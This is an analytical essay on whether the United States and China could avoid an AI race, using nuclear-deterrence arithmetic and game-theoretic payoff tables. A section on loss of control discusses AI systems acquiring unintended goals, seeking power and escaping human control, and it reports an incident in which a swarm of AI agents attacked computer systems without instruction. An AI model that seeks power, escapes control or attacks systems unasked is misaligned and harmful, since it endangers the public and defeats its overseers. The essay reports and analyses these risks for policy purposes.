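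Physical construction is harder to speed up. Finke reports that the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest plan for a one-gigawatt centre is 12 months, even though these projects have almost unlimited money. A leader three months ahead could hardly finish one such building, let alone a new fleet or a national missile shield, before its rival had models as good as those the leader started with.

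Economic growth is a slower route to dominance, but potentially a more powerful one. Suppose AI lets the leader's economy grow by 30% a year while its rival's grows by 3%. The ratio of the leader's economy to the rival's would double in three years and rise about tenfold in ten. That would give the leader an overwhelming advantage in any long war decided by production. But such a gradual shift would leave room for bargaining, and it would require the rival to remain unable for ten years to copy a technology that it now copies in months.

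The country with the best models might not grow fastest. According to The Next Web's summary of the AI Index, China invests far more than the United States in energy and manufacturing infrastructure. If factories and power plants are the main limit on growth, China could gain more from slightly worse models than the United States gains from the best ones. Fearon similarly suspects that the country that best uses AI to make its defence industry more productive will gain the most militarily, and that its success will depend more on its government and society than on the AI.

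Fearon argues that even a huge industrial lead now gives a country much less military advantage than it once did. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion and have let it resist American pressure to stop building more. Before 1945, a country of that size would have been helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally.

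### Escaping nuclear retaliation

Nuclear deterrence rests on the ability to absorb a surprise attack and still destroy the attacker's cities, which strategists call a secure second strike. Fearon sees two ways for an AI leader to escape this deterrence, either by destroying its rival's nuclear forces before they are used or by building a nearly perfect defence against them. He thinks neither is likely unless AI makes targeted mind control possible and one side gets it first.

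A disarming strike would have to deal with several kinds of forces at the same moment:

- **Submarines.** The leader has to find every submarine at sea and sink them all together, since any crew that survives can fire back. If AI made the oceans transparent, countries could move their missile submarines into large lakes. Fearon credits a colleague, Andrew Lim, with suggesting Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters can't follow.
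- **Mobile missiles.** Launchers on trucks can drive away after a satellite has spotted them, so the leader has to track each one until the moment of impact and tell it apart from decoys. Bombers can hide or stay in the air, and crews may have buried spare weapons.
- **Command systems.** A cyberattack that cut the links between leaders and launch crews would buy time, but the crews could restore the links. The leader would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before then. Defenders can isolate their systems more strictly and use random code tables printed on paper.

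The leader also has to combine data from thousands of sensors into one correct picture. Edward Geist, whose work Fearon draws on, argues that defenders can make this problem as hard as they like by adding decoys, perhaps too hard for any computer. Nobody can rehearse the operation under real conditions. Fearon doubts that AI could reliably estimate the plan's chance of working, even if the plan were good.

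Even a small failure rate in a disarming strike would be disastrous. Suppose the rival has 300 warheads on separate launchers, and the leader's strike has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average three warheads survive, and the chance that none survives is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. If the chance of destroying each warhead rises to 99.9%, there is still a 26% chance that at least one survives. To be 95% sure of destroying them all, the leader must miss fewer than two launchers in 10,000.

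Missile defence helps, but not enough. If the leader carries out the 99% strike and then shoots down nine in ten of the surviving warheads, the chance that at least one gets through is again 26%. The calculation assumes that failures are independent, but in reality one undetected submarine could carry dozens of warheads, and one flaw in the tracking software could spare a whole class of launchers. Linked failures make a perfect result more likely than the example suggests, but a failure would leave many more than three warheads.

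The rival can also work around a defence that intercepts nearly everything. Fearon mentions missiles that change course unpredictably, undersea drones, and small nuclear devices smuggled into the leader's cities in advance. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, seems partly a response to American missile defence. Patell and Guest cite analyses by Winter-Levy and Lalwani, by Mitre and colleagues, and by Coates to support their doubts about a decisive advantage. Coates, whose paper was still forthcoming in February 2026, concludes that having powerful AI alone would probably not bring a decisive advantage.

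These arguments are strong for large arsenals and weaker for small ones. Against 20 warheads instead of 300, the same strike, with a 99% chance of destroying each warhead, has an 82% chance of destroying them all. North Korea may therefore be less safe from an AI-enabled opponent than Fearon's account implies, while Russia and the United States are very safe. The countermeasures Fearon describes also take time. A rival can't build new submarines during a three-month surge in the leader's abilities, so it has to rely on what it already has or can improvise.

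Fearon also concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could extort or brainwash the people who control nuclear weapons, though he thinks nuclear war might not be among the five worst problems in such a world. He grants, too, that AI could make a first strike more likely to succeed without making it safe, which would push threatened states into expensive and dangerous efforts to restore their deterrent.

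Nuclear deterrence also doesn't protect everything a state values. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A weaker state will accept a very high risk to survive, but much less to keep a distant island. Most states have no nuclear weapons and can't bid unless an ally bids for them. An AI leader that couldn't overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents could still dominate these states.

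### How much doubt an agreement can bear

In the baseline example (V = 10, δ = 0.9, F = 4), a deal was possible as long as the rival put the chance of a decisive advantage below about 44%. A short formula shows where that limit comes from. Let π be that chance, and suppose that otherwise the balance of power stays as it is. In later periods, the rival can then count on 6 if nothing changes and on 0 if the leader becomes dominant. The most the leader can credibly offer is

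1 + 0.9 × 6 × (1 − π) = 6.4 − 5.4π

This falls to 4 when π is about 0.44. At that limit, the leader has to give up all of today's benefit, and if it doesn't become dominant, it keeps only the 40% of later benefits that it could have taken by force.

Few leaders would sign such a treaty. An ordinary even split gives the rival 0.5 now and, if the leader doesn't become dominant, half of everything later. This is worth 5 − 4.5π to the rival, so it accepts only if π is no more than about 0.22. If π is between 0.22 and 0.44, an agreement is still possible, but the leader has to offer its rival better terms.

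Both limits depend on how destructive a war would be today. For the most generous offer, they are:

| Share of all value that war destroys | What the rival gets by fighting now | Highest π at which a deal exists |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5 | 0.29 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.44 |
| 40% | 3 | 0.68 |
| 60% | 2 | 0.86 |
| 80% | 1 | 1 |

Nuclear weapons therefore help an agreement in two ways. They make the leader less likely to become dominant, and they make war more destructive, so the rival can tolerate a higher risk of dominance before going to war. The second effect is smaller if the rival can stop the leader by sabotage without starting a nuclear war.

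Doubt also reduces the leader's temptation to cheat on a promise not to acquire the advantage. The earlier example assumed that a finished system would certainly be decisive, so secret building was worthwhile if its chance of success, q, was above one in six. If the system is decisive only with probability π, and otherwise leaves the leader in an even fight worth 4, the leader gains by cheating only when π × q is above one in six. A leader that put π at one in three would need a better than even chance of finishing undetected, and one that put π below one in six would have no reason to cheat, however poor the inspectors were. Here π is the leader's own estimate, which may differ from its rival's.

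### Why the sceptics may be right and the deal may still fail

The rival decides whether to accept an offer, so the deal depends on the rival's estimate of π. Suppose an assessor in Washington has read Fearon and put π at 0.05. If Beijing puts it at 0.5, even the most generous offer in the baseline fails, although the danger Beijing fears may be technically impossible. Mueller argues that for this reason, the actual rate of progress towards AGI matters less for stability than what leaders believe about it. Weisiger, a sceptic, likewise concludes that military AI will be destabilising only if leaders accept exaggerated claims about its immediate effects.

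Claims that AI will bring lasting dominance are common, and some come from the leading country itself. If an American official makes this claim to voters, Chinese leaders hear it too. That makes later reassurances harder for them to believe, and they can't check the private models that would settle whether the claim is true.

A government may not have a single estimate, either. If half of its leaders put π at 0.1 and the other half at 0.8, the average is 0.45, just above the limit in the baseline. Most of the sceptics' evidence would not change this average, because it would go to people who already agree with it. Patell and Guest point out that a state that sees a threat to its survival might accept even the risk of nuclear war to remove it, so the more fearful half of the leaders could also have more than half of the influence.

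Some evidence suggests that Chinese officials hear a more reassuring account. In October the state newspaper China Daily reported in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) that Chinese models were within about 3% of their American rivals. A leadership that believed this would worry less about falling permanently behind. But the newspaper has reasons to advertise Chinese success, and its reports don't show what intelligence agencies tell Xi Jinping. Chinese leaders could also misjudge the gap, as their American counterparts seem to have done. US policymakers took comfort in estimates of a lead of six to 12 months until Kimi K3 appeared in July, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

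### Evidence that should change the estimate

An assessor should look for evidence about each step separately, and ask whether the rival can see it as well.

| Step | Evidence that should raise π | Evidence that should lower π |
|---|---|---|
| Lead in models | One lab's private models turn out to be far ahead of anything public | Rivals match each new model within weeks |
| Lasting lead | Chinese progress stalls after the US blocks distillation and chip smuggling | Labs in both countries report similar gains from AI-run research, or a thief obtains the best weights |
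| Weapons and growth | AI breaks into military networks that skilled teams are defending, or one economy starts growing by tens of percent a year | Defenders use the same models to close holes faster than attackers find them |
| Deployment | AI-run factories switch to new weapons within weeks | Shortages of power, chips and parts persist |
| Nuclear escape | A navy tracks all of a rival's submarines continuously | Rivals add decoys, mobile launchers and separate command links |

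For a nuclear-armed rival, π can't be higher than the chance that the leader escapes retaliation. A higher benchmark score, or a gap that grows from three months to five, should therefore change π little, because it is almost no evidence about whether the rival's submarines can be tracked. Suppose an assessor gives each of the first four steps 85%, so that all four together have a 52% chance. If the chance of escaping retaliation after that is one in ten, π is about 0.05, and even certainty about the first four steps would raise it only to 0.1. If better submarine tracking raised the chance of escape to one in two, π would be 0.26, which is already too high for an even split in the baseline.

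## Weighing the catastrophic risk that rivals share

Suppose that nothing lowers the rival's estimate of π, and both states expect whoever builds superintelligence first to dominate. The adviser still needs the second premise, that the leader gains more by taking the advantage than by keeping its word. One reply is that a state that rushes may lose control of the system it builds, and a system able to defeat every foreign army could also destroy the state that owns it.

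The reply supports only a promise not to acquire the advantage. A leader that already has superintelligence under control has survived the danger, so the danger gives it no reason to keep a promise not to exploit its advantage.

### The argument that a race defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman develop this reply in *The Manhattan Trap*. They grant the assumptions behind the case for racing, then ask what else follows from them. One assumption is that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage. The other is that states act rationally, understand what superintelligence could do, and put their own survival first, a view called defensive realism. A state that didn't understand the technology would have no reason to race.

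From these assumptions they derive three dangers. The first is preventive war.

The second is loss of control, meaning that people can no longer restrain a system that acts in ways they didn't intend. Engineers might specify the wrong goals, or training might instil different goals from the ones they specified. A capable system might then seek power as a means to almost any goal. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is, but they argue that the danger is worse if AI can give a decisive advantage. A system that can overwhelm the great powers threatens everyone if it escapes control. Escape is also more likely, because the sudden leap that a decisive advantage requires would probably come from AI doing the research. Control methods that worked on one generation could fail on the next before anyone had developed new ones, and a race would draw people and money away from developing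 them.

The point about stakes is hard to dispute. The point about likelihood is weaker, because fast progress leaves less time to solve the control problem but doesn't show that the problem is hard. Still, an adviser who expects a sudden leap can't comfortably assume that engineers will have years to test, so anyone who puts π high should usually put the chance of catastrophe higher too.

The third danger is concentrated power at home. The few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their own courts, legislature and army as over foreign states. Katzke and Futerman therefore doubt that liberal democracy would survive an American victory, although protecting it is the usual reason given for racing. This danger restrains governments less than the other two do. Legislators and voters have reason to fear it, but a leader who expects to control the system may see it as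 a benefit.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Danger alone doesn't stop a race, as Katzke and Futerman show with an example. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence and either lose control of it or have the United States at its mercy. A government that considers these outcomes equally bad will build, because 10% is the lower risk, even though building risks everyone's survival.

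The physicist Arthur Compton, discussing the chance that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere, thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. Katzke and Futerman's argument doesn't require governments to be that selfless, because the 20% isn't fixed. If an agreement cut it to 5%, the same selfish government would hold back.

Whether the agreement lasts depends on what each state would do if it were sure the other would hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would race anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use these payoffs to describe the view they oppose. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the state choosing the row.

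| | Other state holds back | Other state races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Race** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Racing brings a state a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if the other state holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 2, although both could have had 3 by holding back. Trust doesn't help, because a state that trusted the other to hold back would still race.

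Katzke and Futerman think that the dangers of a race produce a trust dilemma instead. Their payoffs, arranged in the same way, are:

| | Other state holds back | Other state races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **Race** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If a state is sure the other will hold back, it now gets 10 by holding back too and only 2 by racing. If it expects the other to race, it still prefers to race, because racing gets it 1 and holding back gets it 0. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable outcomes, and both states prefer mutual restraint.

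The two states need only a little confidence in each other to reach mutual restraint. If p is the chance that the other state holds back, restraint is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so restraint is better when p is above one in nine. If mutual restraint were worth only 3 rather than 10, p would have to be above one half. This is why Katzke and Futerman think an agreement could work even if verification were far from perfect. *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a shorter version of their argument, adds that states will tolerate more imperfection the worse they expect a race to be.

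But nobody has measured the 10 or the 2, and the whole disagreement depends on what a state gets by racing alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first revise their own table to reflect catastrophic risk, cutting the payoff from mutual racing from 2 to 1. This leaves the prisoner's dilemma in place, since each state still gets 4 from racing alone and only 3 from mutual restraint. They then cut the payoff from racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner might not achieve dominance. A state that trusts the other is now indifferent, but the slightest doubt would lead it to race. They note that extinction may be far worse than a rival's victory, which would favour restraint more than their numbers do. Shared danger changes the game only if it also threatens a state that races alone.

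Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research institute RAND, state the condition exactly. The first state to build AGI gets A and the second gets B. A state that keeps to a careful pace while the other speeds up finishes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either speeds up, both bear a cost c from the added danger. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

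(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a trust dilemma when c is larger. The left side is what a state gains by speeding up alone: better odds of winning, multiplied by the value of coming first. If the winner gets 10, the loser gets nothing, and the careful state wins one time in ten, that gain is 4. A shared cost above 4 makes mutual restraint stable.

In their second model, the race runs over many rounds, and each round brings some benefit from ordinary AI progress. If careful development brings more of that benefit, restraint can hold even when c is somewhat too small, provided that AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round. This effect weakens as AGI gets closer. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also written for RAND, adds risks that accumulate over time and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

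### How much danger is enough

The baseline example, again with illustrative figures, can show how large the danger has to be. Two states that keep a promise not to acquire the advantage split a benefit worth 10 equally. Suppose they still face a 5% chance of catastrophe, perhaps from a project outside the agreement, and that a catastrophe would leave both with nothing. Keeping the agreement is then worth 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 to each.

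One rival could instead build in secret. Suppose it has a 90% chance of finishing before the other can respond, and gets nothing if it fails. If z is the chance that its rushed project causes a catastrophe, cheating is worth 9(1 − z). Restraint is better only when z is at least 47%, and few people think the danger is that high.

If better detection cuts the cheater's chance of success to 55%, cheating is worth 5.5(1 − z), and restraint is better once z reaches 14%.

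Moderate catastrophic risk and moderately effective inspections can together sustain restraint when neither would be enough alone, because their effects multiply. If q is the cheat's chance of success and z is the chance of catastrophe, restraint holds when q(1 − z) is below 0.475. Without any risk of catastrophe, inspectors would have to stop more than half of all secret projects, and without inspectors, z would have to be above 52% if the cheat were certain to succeed.

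A realistic value for z is hard to estimate. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. This is a judgement based partly on a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, who were themselves guessing. Between 38% and 51% of them saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on that scale. If the 15% figure is right, restraint only just holds with the better detection and fails badly without it.

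Getting caught also has to hurt. The 14% assumes that a cheat whose project fails loses everything. In the earlier examples, a state caught in time could still expect 4 from a fight on even terms, or 2 after a harsher response. If discovery also stops the dangerous work, the thresholds change:

| What a caught cheat still gets | z needed if secret projects succeed 90% of the time | z needed if they succeed 55% of the time |
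|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 14% |
| 2 | 49% | 30% |
| 4 | 52% | 46% |

In the bottom row, much better detection lowers the threshold by only six points, because the owner of a secret project loses almost nothing if inspectors find it.

The analysis so far has treated a catastrophe as no worse than losing the race. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, shows how much this assumption matters. In its model, a mutual pause brings neither gain nor loss, and a state that builds alone either wins or destroys everyone. If destruction is as bad as winning is good, the game becomes a trust dilemma when the chance of destruction exceeds 50%. That threshold falls to 10% if destruction is nine times as bad as winning is good, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

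The baseline thresholds move the same way, falling from 47% to 25% and from 14% to 8% if each side's payoff from catastrophe is −10 instead of zero. They never fall below 5%, however bad the catastrophe, because the agreement itself carries a 5% risk. Stressing how bad extinction would be therefore doesn't strengthen the case for an agreement that doesn't reduce the risk.

Roussel and colleagues give formulas that combine the size of the catastrophe with the value of winning. In one of their cases, an evenly matched state that races while the other pauses raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. With their 15% risk of catastrophe, a mutual pause is stable if catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If the loser still received 30% of what the winner gets, that threshold would fall to 0.8 times. An agreement can therefore hold with less fear of catastrophe if states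 doubt that winning would bring dominance, as discussed in the previous section.

### Confidence in the other side

Above these thresholds, mutual restraint becomes stable, but mutual racing remains stable too, so each state still has to judge whether the other will hold back. Suppose z is 50%, which is above the threshold for either level of detection, and that when a secret project fails, the other state takes the whole prize.

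If secret projects succeed 90% of the time, a state that holds back while the other cheats can expect a payoff of only 0.5, so it should hold back only if it is at least 89% sure that the other will hold back too. If secret projects succeed 55% of the time, the state can expect 2.25 even against a cheat, and it needs to be only 11% sure. In a trust dilemma, detection therefore also protects a state that has trusted the wrong partner.

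The LessWrong essay notes that fear of losing can't turn its trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma, because the threshold between the two games doesn't depend on how bad losing is. But that fear does mean a state must be more confident that its rival will hold back before it does so itself. Two governments could both prefer mutual restraint and still race because each fears being the only one to stop.

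*Racing to Ruin* (2026) reaches a similar result for two companies whose progress raises the risk of a disaster that would wipe out both their profits. Even if each company sees the other's progress immediately, competition leads them to advance the technology up to a definite limit. That limit is higher when information arrives more slowly, and when trust is low, every stable pattern of behaviour ends in disaster. Companies aren't states, but the result suggests that a shared danger may not produce restraint by itself.

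### Why frightened states may still race

Both sides may agree that AI is dangerous but blame the danger on the other's carelessness. Suppose a government thinks its own engineers would run a 5% risk of catastrophe and the rival's engineers a 50% risk. With a 55% chance of success, cheating looks worth 5.5 × 0.95 = 5.2, which is more than 4.75. The rival's supposed recklessness becomes another reason to finish first. Both governments can reason this way, each convinced that it is the careful one. Abraham and colleagues' model leaves this out because both states in it have the same view of the risks.

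A government may also think that safety research has solved the problem. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), another model of two competing firms, the risk of disaster depends on how far the most capable AI exceeds what is safe, so a firm that improves its AI only as fast as safety allows runs no risk. If states believed that safety had caught up, z would fall towards the 5% that remains under the agreement, and restraint would then hold only if a secret project had less than an even chance of success. A limit that rises as safety improves would give the parties less reason to break it, but they would have to agree on how to measure safety. A state that made a safety breakthrough in secret might prefer to race while its rival was still afraid.

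A simple halt faces a harder problem in the same model, because AI that is already beyond the safe level keeps creating risk during a pause. If that risk were 1% a month, two years of waiting would bring a 21% chance of disaster, far above the 5% in the example. *Racing to Ruin* assumes instead that the danger comes only from developing new technology and ends when development stops. Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on whether the systems companies already run can cause a catastrophe.

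Some supporters of racing deny that slowing down would help. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report their argument that researchers can't learn to control advanced AI without having it to study and to assist them, so a slowdown would delay safety as well. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 for a similar reason, since models were then too weak for researchers to learn what they needed from them. He now considers models a rich source of evidence, and believes that one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. If he is wrong, an agreement might leave z almost unchanged and only postpone the danger.

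A larger lead gives the leader less reason to accept an even split. If two evenly matched states race openly, each expects 5(1 − z), so both prefer an agreement worth 4.75 to each of them when z is above 5%. A leader that would win nine open races out of ten expects 9(1 − z), so it prefers an even split only when z is above 47%. It might accept a split that reflected its lead. With 70% of the benefit, keeping the agreement would be worth 6.65 to the leader, and it would prefer the agreement to an open race if z were above 26%. But the rival's share would then be worth only 2.85. If a secret project gave the rival a 55% chance of winning everything, the rival would cheat unless z were above 48%.

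Roussel and colleagues seem to find the opposite, since their leader is the more willing to pause. The results differ because their states pause to make their systems safe, without dividing the prize, and the leader remains the likely winner afterwards. If the leader in the case described above instead has a 90% chance of winning, it pauses even if catastrophe is no worse than losing. The rival joins in only if catastrophe is at least 3.7 times as bad as winning is good. Otherwise, the leader may pause while the rival races to overtake it, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion.

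*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also suggests that the trailing side takes more risks. The evidence is limited, because the result came from an exploratory analysis and the danger fell on individual players rather than on everyone. Even so, a pause that freezes the ranking puts most of the temptation on the weaker side, while an even split puts it on the leader. Salib's warning that China won't accept permanent second place applies even if Beijing is thoroughly afraid of AI.

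Leaders also have private reasons to hurry. A commenter on the LessWrong essay points out that getting superintelligence soon could let a person live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. An ageing ruler might therefore accept a risk that the country as a whole would refuse.

### What leaders said about the risk in 2026

Every value of z in these examples is somebody's belief. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control has been rising since 2023, and cite open letters from scientists, opinion polls, the first AI safety summit and President Biden's executive order on AI safety. Most of this evidence shows what researchers and the public think, and decision-makers may disagree. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

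In the 2026 OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to. Amodei gave the incident as one of his two reasons for slowing down. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet within six to 12 months, and he wanted governments to try to coordinate, including with authoritarian states. He also wrote that milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. That should make it harder for American officials to believe that only a careless rival runs the risk, though Chinese officials could conclude that the Americans are the careless ones.

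Xi Jinping spoke about the danger more directly than before. In July he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must keep improving their measures to "forestall loss of control", according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The memo also quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's 2025 warning about "reckless competition" among countries. MIRI campaigns for a halt to superintelligence and collected these statements to show that China is willing to cooperate, so its selection probably makes the case look stronger than it is. But other outlets also reported the speech, including the German broadcaster DW, which quotes Xi's call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI under human control.

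China specialists disagree about how much to read into this. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says the speech contains Xi's first known mention of loss of control in connection with AI. She isn't sure that he means the same thing by it as Western safety researchers do. In Chinese policy, "controllable" technology can also be technology that is politically compliant, secure against hackers or made in China. A leader worried mainly about political control might tighten censorship at home and see no need for a treaty.

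In the same collection, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group sees a small but real change in Chinese officials' attitudes. She writes that they treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, and take it more seriously now that those models are approaching the frontier. She leaves open whether they are acting out of conviction or seeking influence abroad. Unofficial contacts may help clarify what each side means. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* describes a trip to China on which the American visitors made loss of control their shared focus.

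Trump's statements were inconsistent. In September he blamed warnings about AI on unnamed "negative forces" but accepted that some regulation was needed (PBS News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). He was speaking after two Anthropic researchers warned that AI could cause human extinction (CNA, *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI*, 2026).

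Later that month Trump hosted Xi at the White House, where Xi said that AI must always remain under human control. The two governments set up a channel for discussing AI's risks and benefits. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that strong joint action is very difficult because both value AI for global competition.

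In October, Trump acknowledged that AI development needs oversight, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Трамп согласился с необходимостью «присмотра» за ИИ* (2026). By November 9, he was again calling the risks exaggerated and saying that people could control them, according to the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti's *Трамп заявил, что риски ИИ преувеличены и их можно контролировать* (2026). He also spoke of "joint guardrails" with Xi that month. The two positions are compatible, because a president can want guardrails against hackers or terrorists without believing that AI might escape control.

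The public record therefore shows more concern in Beijing than in the White House, though neither leader has given a number and both speak for effect. Suppose Xi puts z at 30% and Trump puts it at 5%. If a country that cheats and fails gets nothing, China would keep the agreement as long as a secret project had less than a 68% chance of success, while the United States would keep it only if that chance were below 50%. Xi's greater fear can't make up for Trump's lesser fear, because Beijing also has to consider what Washington will do. Negotiators who want the agreement to last should design its inspections and penalties for the government that fears AI less.

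## Judging what the leader would lose by breaking its word

A government that fears AI very little may still keep an agreement if breaking it would mean losing something else it values. In ordinary diplomacy, that is usually the other side's future cooperation. The adviser replies that a state with a decisive advantage no longer needs anyone's cooperation.

### How repeated dealings sustain a promise

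A miller who delivers short sacks to a baker gains a little flour this week but may lose a customer for years. The baker doesn't need a court, because the miller can see that he will earn more by being honest. In *How to Promote Cooperation*, the political scientist Axelrod draws on computer tournaments and mathematical analysis to argue that egoists with no authority over them can keep cooperating by reciprocating, provided that the "shadow of the future", the weight of later dealings against a gain today, is long enough.

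The prisoner's dilemma in the previous section shows how long is long enough. Each state gets 3 a period if both hold back, 4 if it races alone, and 2 if both race. If they play only once, both race. If they play in every period, each can hold back until the other races, and then race for good. A state that keeps holding back gets 3 in every period, which is worth 3/(1 − δ). A state that cheats gets 4 once and 2 in every later period, which is worth 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good when

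δ ≥ (4 − 3)/(4 − 2) = 1/2

The numerator is the extra payoff from cheating instead of cooperating, and the denominator is how far the cheat's payoff falls once punishment begins. With δ at 0.9, holding back is worth 30 and cheating is worth 22, so both states keep their word even if neither trusts the other.

This assumes that each state notices cheating after one period. If it took ten, the cheat would get 4 in each of those ten periods before the punishment started, and holding back would be the better choice only if 0.9 to the power of 10 were at least one half, but it is about 0.35. With these figures, the promise holds only if inspectors find a violation within six periods.

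### When nobody can punish

The other state punishes a cheat by holding it to 2 instead of 3. If racing alone brings a decisive advantage, the other state can't do this, and the cheat gets 4 in every period, worth 40 in all. Patience no longer protects the agreement, because 4 beats 3 in every period, and a patient government has even more reason to cheat because it cares more about lasting dominance. Fearon's gunslingers face the same problem, since whoever shoots first never meets the other again.

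The prospect of dominance can also undermine cooperation before either state is dominant. If both states know when one will stop needing the other, neither has a reason to cooperate in the last period before that date. With no future cooperation to protect, neither has a reason to cooperate in the period before that, and so on back to the present. An uncertain date does less damage. If there is a 20% chance in each period that the relationship ends regardless of what either state does, δ falls from 0.9 to 0.72, which is still above one half.

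A cheat may also be unsure of escaping punishment. Let s be the chance that racing alone puts the cheat permanently beyond punishment. Cheating is then worth 22 + 18s, and holding back is still better if s is below about 44%. (It is a coincidence that the baseline has the same limit on π, the chance that the leader's advantage is decisive.) So the pessimist's argument holds only if the violation itself gives the cheat a high chance of escape.

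In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a February 2026 RAND essay, Mazarr doubts that any single moment will free the leader from repeated dealings with its rivals. He expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly, through many small steps. Some fields, such as biology and strategic decision-making, may be too complex for greater intelligence to bring proportionate gains. In others, people will still have to validate discoveries and manufacture goods. A state that is far ahead in one field but level in another still needs things from its rivals, so it has to keep dealing with them.

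Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and that the United States show restraint in using new AI capabilities. He accepts that there is too little trust for these promises to solve the problem alone, but sees them as a base for further measures. This is plausible because each further small promise gives both sides more to lose. His argument is weaker if AI research speeds itself up and the small steps follow one another within weeks. A good record on small promises is also weak evidence of how a state will behave once it no longer needs partners, because a state that planned to dominate would keep those promises too until then.

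### How much domination would have to waste

Even if no one can punish the leader, taking everything by force may destroy some of what is at stake. Suppose domination would waste w of the 10 at stake. The leader could then keep only 10 − w by force, so it would do no worse by leaving its rival a share worth w.

In the baseline example, where the rival needs at least 4, the leader's best offer under certain dominance is 1 + 0.9w, so w has to be at least 3.3, the third of the total mentioned earlier. If the advantage is only 60% likely to be decisive, and power otherwise stays balanced, the best offer is

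1 + 0.9 × (0.6w + 0.4 × 6)

This reaches 4 when w is about 1.6. In both cases the leader gives up all of today's benefit and everything later that it couldn't take by force. A more realistic leader might propose an even split and, if it became dominant, cut its rival's share to w. That takes more waste:

| Chance that the advantage is decisive | Waste needed for the most generous offer | Waste needed for an even split that the leader may later cut |
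|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| 60% | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| 80% | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| 100% | 3.3 | 3.9 |

A leader that is certain of dominance would keep an even split permanently only if domination wasted 5, or half of everything.

Only the leader's own losses count, because a conquered country might suffer terribly without giving its conqueror any reason to stop. How large those losses must be depends on what the leader wants. If its satisfaction rose in proportion to its share of the world economy, domination would have to waste more than 50% of the satisfaction of owning everything before the leader preferred an equal split. But if half of a vastly larger economy would give it 70% of that satisfaction, a loss of just over 30% would be enough. A government that wants prosperity is easier to satisfy with a share than one that wants supremacy for its own sake.

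### What a dominant state could still lose

**Trade** is the most obvious loss. American AI depends on advanced chips made in Taiwan, and the factories there use lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make. A leader that lost access to either would be in serious trouble for years. But a dominant state might eventually build its own factories or seize foreign ones. A disruption that halved the leader's benefit for three periods would remove only 1.4 of its total benefit of 10, while a permanent one would remove 5. Losses that a country can repair therefore do little to restrain a patient leader.

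**Foreign talent and knowledge** matter a great deal while a country is building advanced AI. Many researchers at American AI companies came from abroad, including from China, and the companies also learn from work that foreign laboratories publish. A state that frightened other countries might lose both. But if the leader gains its advantage through an intelligence recursion, AI systems will be doing the research, and foreign researchers will be much less useful to it.

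**Willing allies** provide bases, intelligence and markets that a state would otherwise have to pay for or take. An ally that watched the leader break its word to a rival would wonder whether it would be next. It might close its ports or build its own nuclear weapons. This loss is harder to repair than a broken supply chain, because a dominant state can't produce goodwill by itself. But allies that had feared the rival more than the leader might be relieved to see the rival fall, and others might decide they had no choice but to stay friendly.

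**Ruling by force** uses up resources for as long as it lasts. Fearon concludes, in Perry World House's collection, that military action does not turn new weapons or higher productivity into control of territory or governments. He is writing mainly about nuclear-armed opponents, but weaker ones can also exhaust an occupier. The United States had overwhelming military superiority in Afghanistan for 20 years, yet the Taliban retook the country in 2021. If garrisons and repression used up a fifth of the benefit in every period, they would waste 2. Adding the three-period trade disruption would bring the total to 3.4, just over the 3.3 that a deal requires.

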